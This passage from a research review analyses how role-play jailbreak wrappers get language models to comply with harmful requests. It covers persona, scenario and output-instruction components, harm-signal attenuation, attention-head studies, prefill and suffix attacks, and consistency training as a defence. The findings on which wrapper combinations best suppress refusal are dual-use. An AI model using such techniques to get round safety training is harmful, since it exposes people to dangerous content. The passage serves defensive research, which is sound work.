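Refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%. Gemma's refusal rates on clean prompts are probably too low, because refusals were identified by searching for stock phrases for every model except Qwen3. In a later run on about half of the AdvBench requests, which used a language model to judge refusals, Gemma refused 98.8% of the clean prompts.

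The comparison is also confounded by the system message. The Llama and Qwen models received a one-line message describing them as helpful assistants with the clean prompts but not with the wrapped ones, and losing it could explain some of the drop in refusal. But refusals also fell for Gemma, which had no system message in either condition because its prompt format doesn't allow one. The later run treated the system message the same way in every condition, and the average refusal rate of Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%. The missing message therefore can't account for much of the effect on behaviour. It may have affected the internal measurements in the Llama and Qwen models, although Gemma's are similar.

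### Measuring the harm signal in two places

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted to know where in the prompt the difference between harmful and benign requests gets lost. They averaged the residual stream over a set of harmful prompts, did the same for the benign twins, and subtracted the second average from the first. Call the result $r$ for clean prompts and $\delta$ for wrapped ones. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

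$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\lVert r \rVert} \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A score of 1 means that the wrapped prompts show the harmful–benign difference as strongly as the clean ones do, along the same direction. A score of 0 means that nothing remains along that direction.

They computed this score at the tokens of the request, where they call it harmfulness retention, and at the fixed tokens that introduce the assistant's reply, where they call it refusal transfer. The model reads these fixed tokens last, just before it starts to write. In Llama, the wrapped difference at the request was 99% as long as the clean one, with a cosine of 0.81, for a score of about 0.80. At the fixed tokens, it was 29% as long, with a cosine of 0.47, for a score of about 0.14.

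The next table compares requests where the wrapper reversed a refusal with those the model still refused. The scores are for AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of the layers.

| Model | Request, reversed | Request, still refused | Answer start, reversed | Answer start, still refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
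| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

In three of the four models, the score at the request stayed at 0.75–0.80 when the wrapper worked, but the score at the start of the answer fell to 0.09–0.14, compared with 0.26–0.30 when the model still refused. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. It also appeared on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores. The fourth model, Qwen3, never refused a wrapped request, so it has no refusals to compare.

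The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B, where one wrapper raised harmful compliance from 2.5% to 34.2%. Automatically generated role-play prompts produced it too. Letting Qwen3 reason before answering made little difference, and it still complied with about nine in ten wrapped harmful requests.

### Whether the harm signal is lost or left unused

The first two columns of that table show that the harmful–benign difference at the request was about as strong when the jailbreak worked as when it failed, so these wrappers did not succeed by hiding the harm from the model. This goes against the simplest version of the distraction hypothesis, which predicts that recognition of harm weakens as the wrapper has more influence.

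The low scores at the start of the answer are less informative than they look. On clean prompts, the model is about to refuse the harmful request and answer its twin, so $r$ at that point largely measures the difference between refusing and complying. When a wrapper gets the model to comply with both, that difference has to shrink, whatever made the model comply. The gap between reversed and retained refusals follows almost directly from how Chowdhury and colleagues sorted the requests.

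The high scores at the request also need cautious interpretation. These models process text from left to right, so text after the request cannot change the vectors at the request's tokens. Only the persona and the scenario, which come before the request, could have weakened the signal there. Harmful requests also use different words from their harmless twins, so part of the surviving difference may reflect vocabulary rather than a judgement of harm.

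A subtler form of distraction is still possible. The model might register the harm when it reads the request but fail to retrieve it when it starts to answer, because the tokens there attend to the wrapper. Attention dilution would have this effect, but a general loss of attention should also make the model lose the topic, and the model still answers the request in detail. The explanation would therefore require that separate attention heads carry the topic and the harm, and that the wrapper interferes only with the heads that carry the harm.

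### Persona, scenario and output instructions

If wrappers worked only by adding text, each added piece should make the jailbreak somewhat more effective, regardless of the others. Chowdhury and colleagues split their wrappers into a persona, a scenario around the request, and a suffix with the task, rules and output instructions, then tested all eight combinations with the request unchanged. The table shows averages across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, both benchmarks and all four wrappers. Some replies were neither refusals nor harmful, so the rows don't add up to 100.

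| Parts of the wrapper present | Harmful compliance (%) | Refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 |
| Suffix | 26.4 | 64.6 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9 | 40.3 |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8 | 23.7 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 |

The scenario alone raised harmful compliance by 5.4 percentage points and the suffix alone by 12.5. Together they raised it by 51.9 points, about three times the sum of their separate effects. The interaction remains when compliance is measured in odds, a useful check because the 0% and 100% limits on percentages can create false interactions. If the two parts only multiplied the odds of compliance, the combination would reach about 35%, well short of the observed 65.8%.

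With all four models included, adding the scenario to the suffix raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, adding the suffix to the scenario raised it by 53.7, and adding the persona to both raised it by a further 12.4. These figures depend on an automated judge, which marked 9,302 of 58,496 replies as uncertain. If every uncertain label were wrong in the least favourable way, the first two effects would still be positive, but the combined effect of the scenario and suffix might no longer exceed the sum of their separate effects.

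We would expect an interaction like this if the model treats the wrapper as a coherent assignment. The output instructions describe a document, and the scenario gives a reason to write it. The parts also have different effects. Refusal was almost the same whether the scenario was combined with a persona or a suffix, but harmful compliance was 15 points higher with the suffix, which tells the model what to produce if it doesn't refuse.

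Prompt length could still play some part, because each added piece made the prompt longer and no condition replaced a piece with neutral text of the same length. A more precise control would use nearly the same words without the instruction, such as a paragraph that describes a sea captain instead of one that tells the model to speak as him. Both should distract the model about equally, so if only the one with the instruction lowered refusal, the instruction would be responsible.

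### Restoring refusal from inside

Chowdhury and colleagues also edited the residual stream at the start of the answer without changing the prompt. One edit, called repair, adds the missing part of the harmful–benign difference, $r - \delta$, to the wrapped prompt's activations. With the best choice of layer and strength, it restored refusal to 100% in several combinations of model and wrapper. The opposite edit, which removes or reverses the direction of $r$ in clean prompts, prevented up to 96.8% of refusals. These are best cases, because the researchers built and tested the edits on the same requests and picked the strongest results from a large grid of settings.

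In a stricter test, the edit was built from one set of requests and tested on another. It shifted the model's state towards its average state when one part of the wrapper was missing. When the wrapper had no persona, removing the scenario's effect this way cut harmful compliance by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model, and removing the suffix's effect cut it by 10.9 to 35.0 points. The results were much less consistent when the wrapper included a persona.

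The scenario edit also raised refusal of benign requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. It adds the same vector to every prompt, which pushes the model towards refusing in general. Its effect on refusal therefore doesn't show that the wrapper had blocked a signal specific to harm.

A narrower experiment on Llama did better. The researchers took three attention heads in one middle layer and replaced their outputs with those from the same request without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6), while benign refusals rose by only 0.4 points. The likely reason is that the replacement restored the signal each request produces without the scenario, which pushes towards refusal only when the request is harmful.

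These results don't show a working defence. Under the partial wrapper in that test, only 14.3% of Llama's replies to benign requests were useful and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or off the point, so the edit had few useful replies to damage. Most of the test requests had also appeared in the team's earlier analyses. Copying the heads' outputs the other way, into prompts without the scenario, raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points, so these heads carry only part of the scenario's effect.

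It is unclear what the heads respond to. In a small test on 32 requests, Llama refused every request when the scenario described the job as carrying out an activity, but often gave harmful content when it described the job as analysing one. Swapping the heads' outputs between the two kinds of prompt shifted Llama's behaviour in the expected direction. But swapping them between differently worded analysis prompts also changed its behaviour, so the heads' outputs don't cleanly separate the two kinds of prompt. Models are right to treat a request for analysis as safer than a request for instructions, but Llama seems to have applied that rule to how the job was labelled, regardless of what its answer would contain.

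Chowdhury and colleagues claim only that states at the start of the answer influence refusal. They did not show that their edits work by restoring the difference their scores measure, and they don't claim to have traced how information about harm gets from the request to the answer. They use "relay" as a name for a link they propose.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

Other work supports the distinction between detecting harm and refusing. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* compared models' internal representations of ordinary requests that they handled correctly with those of requests they handled wrongly. At the last token of the request, the representations grouped by whether the request was harmful. By the last token of the full prompt, the representations of harmful requests that the model was going to answer resembled those of harmless ones.

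Zhao and colleagues then built a detector from the harmfulness signal alone. Using Qwen2's signal, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated guardrail model. This suggests that Qwen2 already had much of the information it needed to refuse, even when it failed to.

The refusal signal can also return too late. In *HARC*, the refusal signal that a persona had suppressed came back, alongside a strong harm signal, while the model was writing its harmful reply. The harm signal also came back this way under the attack that rewrites requests. The models carried on regardless, as we would expect if their safety training were shallow. A model that was merely distracted by the prompt might be expected to recover once it had harmful text in front of it.

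Qin and colleagues (2026), cited by Chowdhury and colleagues, found that role-playing models sometimes comply even after acknowledging the safety risk in their written reasoning. It is hard to say that these models overlooked the harm. They are more like a student who writes "this sentence is irrelevant" and then uses the number in it than one who never noticed that the sentence was irrelevant.

The split also appears outside role-play. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with access to tools kept substantial information about harmfulness, but turned it into refusal by a different, more easily disturbed threshold. Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before any instruction to use it. An unused tool is close to irrelevant context, so this result fits the distraction hypothesis better than the persona results do.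 However, unlike padding, a tool still indicates what sort of job the model is doing.

How a persona interferes with refusal may depend on the type of model. Bosco and Srinivasan looked for the direction that a role-play wrapper adds to a model's activations. In every non-transformer model they tested, this direction pointed partly against the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.30 in one case. Suppressing the persona direction there left attack success at 79.5%, while strengthening refusal brought it to 38.0% and doing both to 17.5%. In the transformers' residual streams, the two directions were aligned, so this remedy may not work in the models most people use.

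### Nesting and task load

Putting a request inside a story within a story makes it longer, gives the model more to keep track of, and frames it as fiction. *DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of nested layers around the same harmful requests, but every layer was fictional, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having more to track from the effect of the fictional framing. No published study appears to have separated the two, so the common explanation that nested scenarios overload the model is a guess.

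Other studies don't isolate the effect of nesting. *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* compared long, multi-part prompts containing redundant text with short, single-goal prompts, so load, length and form all varied together. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* isolated length better, varying the reasoning from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, but it didn't test nesting.

In the eight-way comparison, placing the request inside a described situation raised harmful compliance by only 5.4 points on its own. This hints that a single level of nesting does little unless it is combined with a persona or output instructions. Deeper nesting might have a different effect, and the comparison used small models from 2024.

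A proper test could put the same request at depths from zero to three, using two kinds of layer. One kind would be fictional, such as a character who tells a story about another character. The other would be equally intricate but plain, such as a summary of a translation of a letter. Neutral text would vary the length separately. If $R$ is the refusal rate, $k$ the depth, $\ell$ the number of tokens, and $f$ is 1 for fiction and 0 otherwise, a simple model of the results is

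$$\ln \frac{R}{1 - R} = \beta_0 - \beta_k k - \beta_f f - \beta_\ell \ln \ell$$

In existing comparisons, depth and fiction increase together, and length often does too, so their coefficients can't be separated. If load lowers refusal, $\beta_k$ should be large, plain layers should lower refusal about as much as fictional ones, and the model should also make more mistakes on a harmless sum at the same depth. If framing lowers refusal, $\beta_f$ should be large, the first fictional layer should cause most of the drop in refusal, and the model should still get the sums right.

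## Whether distraction and jailbreaks use the same parts of the network

An irrelevant sentence and a role-play wrapper could change a model's output through entirely different attention heads. The claim that they share a mechanism requires that at least some of the heads or attention paths that let irrelevant text spoil an ordinary answer also help a wrapper overcome refusal. Researchers have studied distraction and jailbreaks in some detail, but almost always in separate experiments.

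### How irrelevant text weakens a correct answer

Kukreja and colleagues give the most detailed account of ordinary distraction. They put sentences such as "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" in five base models, and compared each run with one that left out the added sentences.

The MLPs add information about Germany to the residual stream at the word "Germany", and this information stayed about as strong when the irrelevant sentence was there. The MLPs also add information about computers at "Computers", and some attention heads copy content from the irrelevant sentence to the last token, where the model produces its answer. The middle-layer heads that pick out an answer stated in the context are more selective, giving 19–27% of their attention to that answer but only about 1% to unrelated filler.

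"Berlin" still loses support. To find the heads involved, Kukreja and colleagues measured how much each head's output at the last token directly raises the logit of the correct answer. Let $g_h(x_i)$ be this direct support from head $h$ on question $x_i$, and $g_h(x_i + c_i)$ the support when irrelevant text $c_i$ is present. Let $a_{h,i}$ be the share of the head's attention that goes from the last token to the irrelevant text. The intrusion score is an average over $N$ examples:

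$$s_{\text{int}}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{h,i}\,\max\bigl(0,\; g_h(x_i) - g_h(x_i + c_i)\bigr)$$

If a head gives 30% of its attention to the irrelevant text on a single example, and its support falls from 0.5 to 0.3, it scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A head that gives no attention to the irrelevant text scores zero, however much its support falls. Kukreja and colleagues call the heads with high scores intrusion heads.

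These heads promote words like "Computers", but what they take from the irrelevant text barely reduces their support for "Berlin". In GPT-2 XL, their direct support for the correct answer fell by 2.95, and the irrelevant text accounted for only 0.04 of that drop. The rest occurred because other tokens, including those in the question, contributed less. The other four models showed the same pattern.

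Attention dilution explains only part of this. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the intrusion heads shifted 9 to 10 percentage points of their attention to the irrelevant text, nearly all of it from the marker at the start of the prompt rather than from the question. In Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-2 XL, the words that state the relation, such as "capital", also lost about 9 points of attention.

### How much accuracy comes back

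Kukreja and colleagues then tried to undo the damage in four base models on four tasks, two in arithmetic and two in answering from documents. One edit, which replaces the last token's residual stream in a late layer with its value from the clean prompt, recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average. They call it an oracle because it needs a run on the clean prompt, which a deployed model would not have. The recovery is weak evidence about where the damage arises, because in three of the four models the replacement happens at layer 30 of 32, where the vector already contains most of what the model needs to answer.

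The other edit is more practical because it needs no clean run. It blocks attention from the last token to the context in about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total. Kukreja and colleagues chose the heads on factual questions and kept them fixed for all four tasks. This recovered 56.9% of the lost accuracy on average. On GSM-IC, for example, Mistral-7B scored 66% on the original problems, 38% with an irrelevant sentence added, and 51% with the sentence added and the heads blocked. Blocking twenty heads recovered only 30.5%, probably because the larger set includes heads that also retrieve useful facts. The average is a little uncertain, since recovery on one medical task is 63.3% in the main results but 45.3% in a breakdown covering only the conditions where they ran every edit.

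Masking has two effects at once. Write a head's output as $P_h + U_h$, where $P_h$ comes from the irrelevant text and $U_h$ from everything else. If the head gives a share $a_h$ of its attention to the irrelevant text, blocking that attention changes the output to

$$\frac{U_h}{1 - a_h}$$

When $a_h = 0.2$, the mask removes $P_h$ and multiplies $U_h$ by 1.25. Kukreja and colleagues separated these two effects. Removing $P_h$ accounted for most of the drop in support for the distracting words, and amplifying $U_h$ increased the head's support for the correct answer.

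The mask may not work by restoring the support that the intrusion score measures. On factual questions, masking ten heads raised the correct answer's logit by only about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B, although irrelevant sentences had lowered it by 1.45 on average. The accuracy gains on longer tasks may come more from keeping distracting content out.

The bigger limitation for jailbreaks is that the circuit analysis used base models, which have no trained refusal for a jailbreak to overcome. Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version do share 13 of their top 20 intrusion heads, but only 6 of the 10 that remain after excluding retrieval heads. Kukreja and colleagues list jailbreak-style prompts among the inputs their findings do not cover.

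### Contextual entrainment

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found a simpler kind of distraction, which they call contextual entrainment. Any token in the context becomes more likely as the next token, even if it is a random word. For example, putting "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes makes "Promotion" a more likely answer. A word's probability can rise 10- to 100-fold, though usually from a very low starting value.

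To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues trained a mask to switch off as few heads as possible while widening the gap between the logits of the correct answer and the distracting word. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mask switched off 30 to 110 of the 1,024 heads, depending on the kind of fact. Switching off the 36 heads found for capital cities lowered the distracting word's average rank among possible next tokens from 38 to 1,290, compared with 1,757 without any context. Performance on other tasks changed little. However, the correct capital ranked first in every condition, so in this test entrainment raised the rank of a wrong answer without causing mistakes.

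Niu and colleagues concluded that each kind of fact has its own entrainment heads. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found more overlap between kinds. They searched for heads on 19 kinds of fact separately and on a mixture of all 19. Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 also appeared in at least one of the separate sets. Switching off the shared heads more than cancelled the distractor's effect on the gap between the two logits, while switching off random heads had almost no effect or a harmful one.

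There is also evidence from chat models. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that masking 2–4% of attention heads cut a sentence-level measure of entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11, while masking the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. Accuracy with distracting context recovered most fully in the instruction-tuned models.

Entrainment heads and intrusion heads seem to be different groups. Kukreja and colleagues found no overlap between their top 20 intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B and the 36 entrainment heads Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. This is weak evidence, because two random sets of those sizes would have no overlap about half the time. The difference in depth is more convincing, since 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the network, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads. A jailbreak could therefore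 depend on one kind of distraction head and not the other.

### Attention paths that jailbreaks need

Jailbreak researchers have mostly blocked whole attention paths. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied optimised strings placed after a harmful request, using 1,000 jailbreaks that had worked on Gemma2-2B. They blocked attention from the string to one later part of the sequence at a time. Blocking the path to the fixed template tokens just before the answer made nearly all the jailbreaks fail, while blocking other paths made far less difference.

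Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether the block worked only by preventing an agreeable first word. They forced the reply to begin with various tokens, including an agreeable one, and the jailbreaks still failed. When they supplied a longer agreeable opening, the block still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most strings.

This identifies a path but not particular heads, because the block covered every head in every layer. It is also hard to compare with the results on distraction, because there the irrelevant sentence comes before the question and can change how the model represents the question, whereas a string after the request can act only through later tokens.

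Kukreja and colleagues' results are consistent with this difference. In four of their five models, restoring the middle-layer heads' clean outputs at the last token recovered 41–90% of the lost logit. Blocking the same heads' attention to the irrelevant text raised the logit by at most 0.17.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied another family of jailbreaks, prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply. An agreeable opening cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon then blocked attention to that opening during the early part of the reply. As the main control, Kwon blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt.

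| Condition | Refusal, chat model | Harmful content, chat model | Harmful content, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill attack, nothing blocked | 3% | 51% | 64% |
| Early attention to the opening blocked | 24% | 18% | 25% |
| Equal attention blocked elsewhere | 1% | 50% | 64% |

Blocking attention later in the reply had almost no effect, and blocking it early raised refusals of benign requests only from 0% to 4%. Phi-3-mini, from another model family, showed the same pattern of refusals. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model showed a similar drop in harmful content, but the return of refusals did not clearly replicate in the chat model of the same size.

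The base-model column shows that most of this effect does not depend on safety training. The base model had no trained refusal for the opening to suppress, yet it also needed that opening to keep producing harmful text. Safety training mainly changes what happens once that dependence is broken. Kwon measured the freed probability that went to refusal words as 0.24 in the chat model and 0.03 in the base model.

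Jailbreaks and distraction both depend on attention to earlier text, but so does almost everything models do well, including following instructions and finishing sentences. This overlap does not make a jailbreak a form of distraction. To support the claim that they share a mechanism, researchers would need to find attention heads that matter especially when text is irrelevant.

### Heads that jailbreaks need

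Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, came closer to testing individual heads. They first tested whether jailbreaks work by making the tokens of the request attend to the wrapper instead of to each other. Harmful wrappers shifted attention this way in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. But the shift was about the same whether the model complied or refused, so it does not explain why some attempts worked. These measurements could still miss a change in a few important heads.

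They then selected heads on one set of jailbreak prompts and tested the effect of removing them on another. Removing the heads lowered harmful compliance and left responses to benign instructions near their usual level, but scaling the heads' outputs up or down had weak and inconsistent effects. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) similarly found that switching off some heads that promote continuing the text made attacks succeed less often, while switching off some that help the model resist harmful requests made attacks succeed more often.

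Gautam and colleagues chose heads for their effect on jailbreaks and did not test them on irrelevant text in ordinary questions. That test is also missing for the three heads that carried part of a scenario's effect in the safety-relay study, and for the guardrail heads that pick out unsafe passages in long inputs. The names of these groups reflect the tests that found them, so some heads could belong to several groups.

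### Three internal failures

"Distraction" can refer to at least three different failures inside the network, and each calls for a different repair.

| Internal failure | Ordinary questions | Jailbreaks | Repair to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request loses attention | In some models, intrusion heads attend less to the question | Guardrails attend less to unsafe text as padding grows | Restore attention to the request |
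| Unwanted content is carried forward | Entrainment raises the probability of words from the context | Suffixes and prefills fail more often when their attention paths are blocked | Block attention to the added text |
| Recognised information has too little effect on the answer | Information about Germany survives, but "Berlin" loses support | The harm signal survives role-play, but the model complies | Strengthen the signal where the answer starts |

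The first two failures are linked, since a head that attends more to the wrapper attends less to everything else. Kukreja and colleagues' method for separating the two effects of a mask could show which matters more for refusal. Researchers could remove the wrapper's contribution without amplifying the rest, or amplify the rest without removing the wrapper's contribution.

The third failure is the closest parallel between the two literatures. In both, the model represents the relevant fact at the right word but uses it too little later. The parallel is loose, though, because an irrelevant sentence weakens support for the answer itself, while a successful role-play wrapper weakens only the refusal and leaves the model able to answer in detail.

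Prefill attacks are weaker evidence for this parallel than they seem. Kwon found that a detector trained on the model's activations rated the requests as harmful even when the model complied. But the attacker's words come after the request, so they could not have changed that rating.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have masked the attention heads identified through ordinary distraction and then measured refusal under jailbreaks. This would be the most direct test of whether distraction and jailbreaks use the same parts of the network, and the methods for it already exist.

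The experiment should use chat models and find the heads in those same models, since the heads found in a base model only partly match those in its chat version. Researchers would choose intrusion heads and shared entrainment heads using ordinary questions with irrelevant text and no harmful requests. They would then keep both sets fixed and check that masking them restores accuracy on new questions, because without that check a failure to restore refusal would mean little.

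The experiment would then apply the same masks to harmful requests under neutral padding, role-play and nesting, with a matching benign request for each. For intrusion heads, the mask would block attention to the added text from the start of the answer and from each token the model then writes. Nesting makes this harder because some words belong to both the story and the request. Switching off whole heads, as in the entrainment studies, avoids having to separate the story from the request.

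Several controls are essential:

- Other heads in the same layers, with the same amount of attention to the wrapper, would show whether distraction heads are special. Hiding a wrapper from almost any set of heads might weaken it.
- Clean harmful requests would show whether switching off heads damages refusal itself.
- Heads chosen on jailbreaks, like those of Gautam and colleagues, would show that the experiment can detect an effect when there is one.
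- Harmless questions under the same persona would show whether the model still follows it. If it stops talking like a sea captain, the mask has hidden the wrapper's instructions, and a return of refusal would not be evidence of distraction.
- Separate scores for harmful content and coherence would keep confused replies from counting as refusals.

Let $R_D$ be the refusal rate with the distraction heads masked and $R_M$ the rate with the matched heads masked. If $b$ is the benign twin of a harmful request $x$, the effect of interest is

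$$\bigl[R_D(w(x)) - R_M(w(x))\bigr] - \bigl[R_D(w(b)) - R_M(w(b))\bigr]$$

Suppose the model refuses 40% of wrapped harmful requests with the distraction heads masked and 15% with the matched heads masked. For benign requests, suppose it refuses 7% and 4%, respectively. The effect is then (40 − 15) − (7 − 4) = 22 percentage points. If the benign difference weren't subtracted, a mask that made the model refuse everything would look like a success.

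A clear effect under padding but not under role-play would support the mechanism claim for padding alone. An effect under both, with the persona still intact, would be the best evidence so far that the two failures share parts of the network. No effect under either would count against these heads, although other heads might be compensating for them. Kwon found that Qwen2.5-1.5B still refused plain harmful requests after any single head was removed, so the test should mask groups of heads of several sizes.

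Researchers should also run the experiment in reverse by masking the heads that jailbreaks depend on while the model solves arithmetic problems that contain irrelevant sentences. If the two failures share these heads, accuracy should rise on those problems and stay the same on the original versions without the irrelevant sentences.

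## Training a model to respond the same with and without the wrapper

Another way to test whether jailbreaks are a failure to ignore context is to train a model to ignore the wrapper, as consistency training does, and see what else changes. Consistency training treats jailbreak text as a cue with no bearing on the right response, like a user's mistaken opinion or the age of Claire's father.

### Matching the reply

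Irpan and colleagues compared two forms of consistency training. The simpler one, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works on the model's output. The researcher gives the model a clean prompt $x$, records its reply $y$, and then trains the model to give that same reply to the wrapped prompt $w(x)$. The loss is the usual one for training on example replies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta\bigl(y_t \mid w(x),\, y_{<t}\bigr), \qquad y \text{ generated from } x \text{ by the model before training}$$

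Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the reply before token $t$. If the model refuses a harmful clean request, it learns to give the same refusal when that request is in the wrapper.

The model supplies the target replies, so nobody has to write them. Irpan and colleagues argue that this avoids two problems with reusing old training data. Replies from an older model can make a newer one less capable and teach it refusal rules that the developer has since changed. But BCT can only extend behaviour the model already has, so a model that answers a harmful request when asked plainly would learn to answer it under every wrapper too.

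### Matching the internal state

The other form, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the residual stream. It trains the model so that its activations on the wrapped prompt resemble those on the clean prompt. If $h_{\theta,l,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ and token $t$, and $\theta_0$ is the model before training, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \frac{1}{|L|\,|S|} \sum_{l \in L} \sum_{t \in S} \bigl\lVert h_{\theta,l,t}(w(x)) - h_{\theta_0,l,t}(x) \bigr\rVert^2$$

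where $L$ is the set of layers and $S$ the set of tokens being compared. The clean activations stay fixed, so training can only move the wrapped state towards the clean one. The loss uses no reply at all.

The set $S$ contains only the shared suffix, the longest run of tokens that both prompts end with. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match activations at every position, the model's behaviour diverged. The wrapper's tokens also have no counterparts in the clean prompt.

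The length of the suffix depends on where the wrapper text is. If a user asks the model to be a sea captain and then asks for the capital of France, the suffix includes the whole question and the fixed tokens that introduce the reply. If the user adds "answer in rhyme" after the question, the suffix includes only those fixed tokens.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues used activation patching to check that matching activations could help. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time. When they replaced its activations with those from the same prompt without the suggestion, it avoided that answer 86% of the time. Patching only layer 20 raised the rate to 65%.

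The paper describes the patching inconsistently. The main text describes patching every position in the prompt, but a figure caption describes patching only the shared suffix. Patching every position would almost guarantee the result, because the model would in effect be answering the clean prompt. Either way, patching's 86% is a rough upper limit for ACT. Training with ACT brought the same model to 64%, so ACT achieved about two fifths of patching's improvement.

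### How well the two methods stopped jailbreaks

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench and put them in several kinds of wrapper, including role-play, added text before or after the request, and long lists of harmless requests. They kept only cases where the model refused the clean request but fulfilled the wrapped one. That left between 830 and 1,330 training pairs, depending on the model.

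They trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off, and tested them on a mix of jailbreaks from training and new ones. They don't report results for the new ones separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement extends to new wrappers.

The table gives the attack success rate on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, and the share of harmless requests that each model answered, both as percentages. The harmless requests are written in the style of jailbreaks and come from part of the WildJailbreak dataset.

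| Model | Attack success, untrained | With ACT | With BCT | Harmless answered, untrained | With ACT | With BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 | 98.1 | 95.2 | 73.1 |

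BCT stopped more jailbreaks than ACT in every model, but it also caused more refusals of harmless requests. The trade-off was largest in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Averaged over ClearHarm and a second jailbreak benchmark, attack success fell from 57.5% to 5.7% with BCT and to 38.1% with ACT. Averaged over two sets of harmless requests, the share answered fell from 93.8% to 75.5% with BCT and to 88.3% with ACT.

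Training on the model's own replies was not essential. Irpan and colleagues also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on replies from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The resulting model had an average attack success rate of about 13% and answered about 85% of the harmless requests. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer its reply to the clean prompt over its reply to the wrapped one, gave nearly the same averages as BCT. Much of the benefit seems to come from training the model to refuse wrapped requests, whatever the source of the refusals.

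In a shorter account of the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues recommend BCT overall, because it simplifies training.

### What ACT's weaker result means for the distraction account

If a wrapper works by disturbing the model's internal state before it replies, then moving that state back towards what it would be without the wrapper, as ACT trains the model to do, should restore refusals. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT prevented only 23% of the attacks on ClearHarm that had succeeded before training, while BCT prevented 96%. This looks like evidence against the idea that wrappers work by distracting the model.

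However, ACT tests the prediction only partly. When wrapper text follows the request, the request falls outside the shared suffix, and the loss covers little more than the start of the assistant's turn. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this made ACT less effective against jailbreaks that add text at the end, although it still reduced them. The loss also ends with the prompt, so the model can still attend to the wrapper while it writes its reply.

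The sycophancy results fit this explanation. In the paper's example, the user's opinion comes before the question, so the suffix covers the whole question. ACT did about as well as BCT on sycophancy. In Gemma 3 27B, the share of wrong suggestions the model resisted rose from 67.8% to 80.1% with ACT and to 79.5% with BCT.

The short suffix can't be the whole explanation, though. ACT prevented 81% of the previously successful attacks on Gemma 2 27B but only 26% on Gemma 3 27B, and Irpan and colleagues built the training wrappers the same way for both models.

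BCT's success isn't clear evidence for distraction either, because BCT does not seem to make the model process the wrapped prompt as if it were clean. Irpan and colleagues tracked the BCT and ACT losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. BCT moved the activations on the wrapped and clean prompts further apart, while ACT moved them closer together but barely reduced the BCT loss. A model can therefore learn to reply as if a cue were absent while the cue still affects its internal state, perhaps even more than before. Irpan and colleagues did not repeat this measurement for jailbreaks.

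The trained models also refused in different ways. After BCT, Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to drop the role and refuse directly. After ACT, it more often stayed in character but withheld the harmful content, which is what we would want from a model that ignores the persona only when deciding whether to help. The researchers drew this comparison from reading the replies and did not count each kind of refusal.

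### Matching attention patterns

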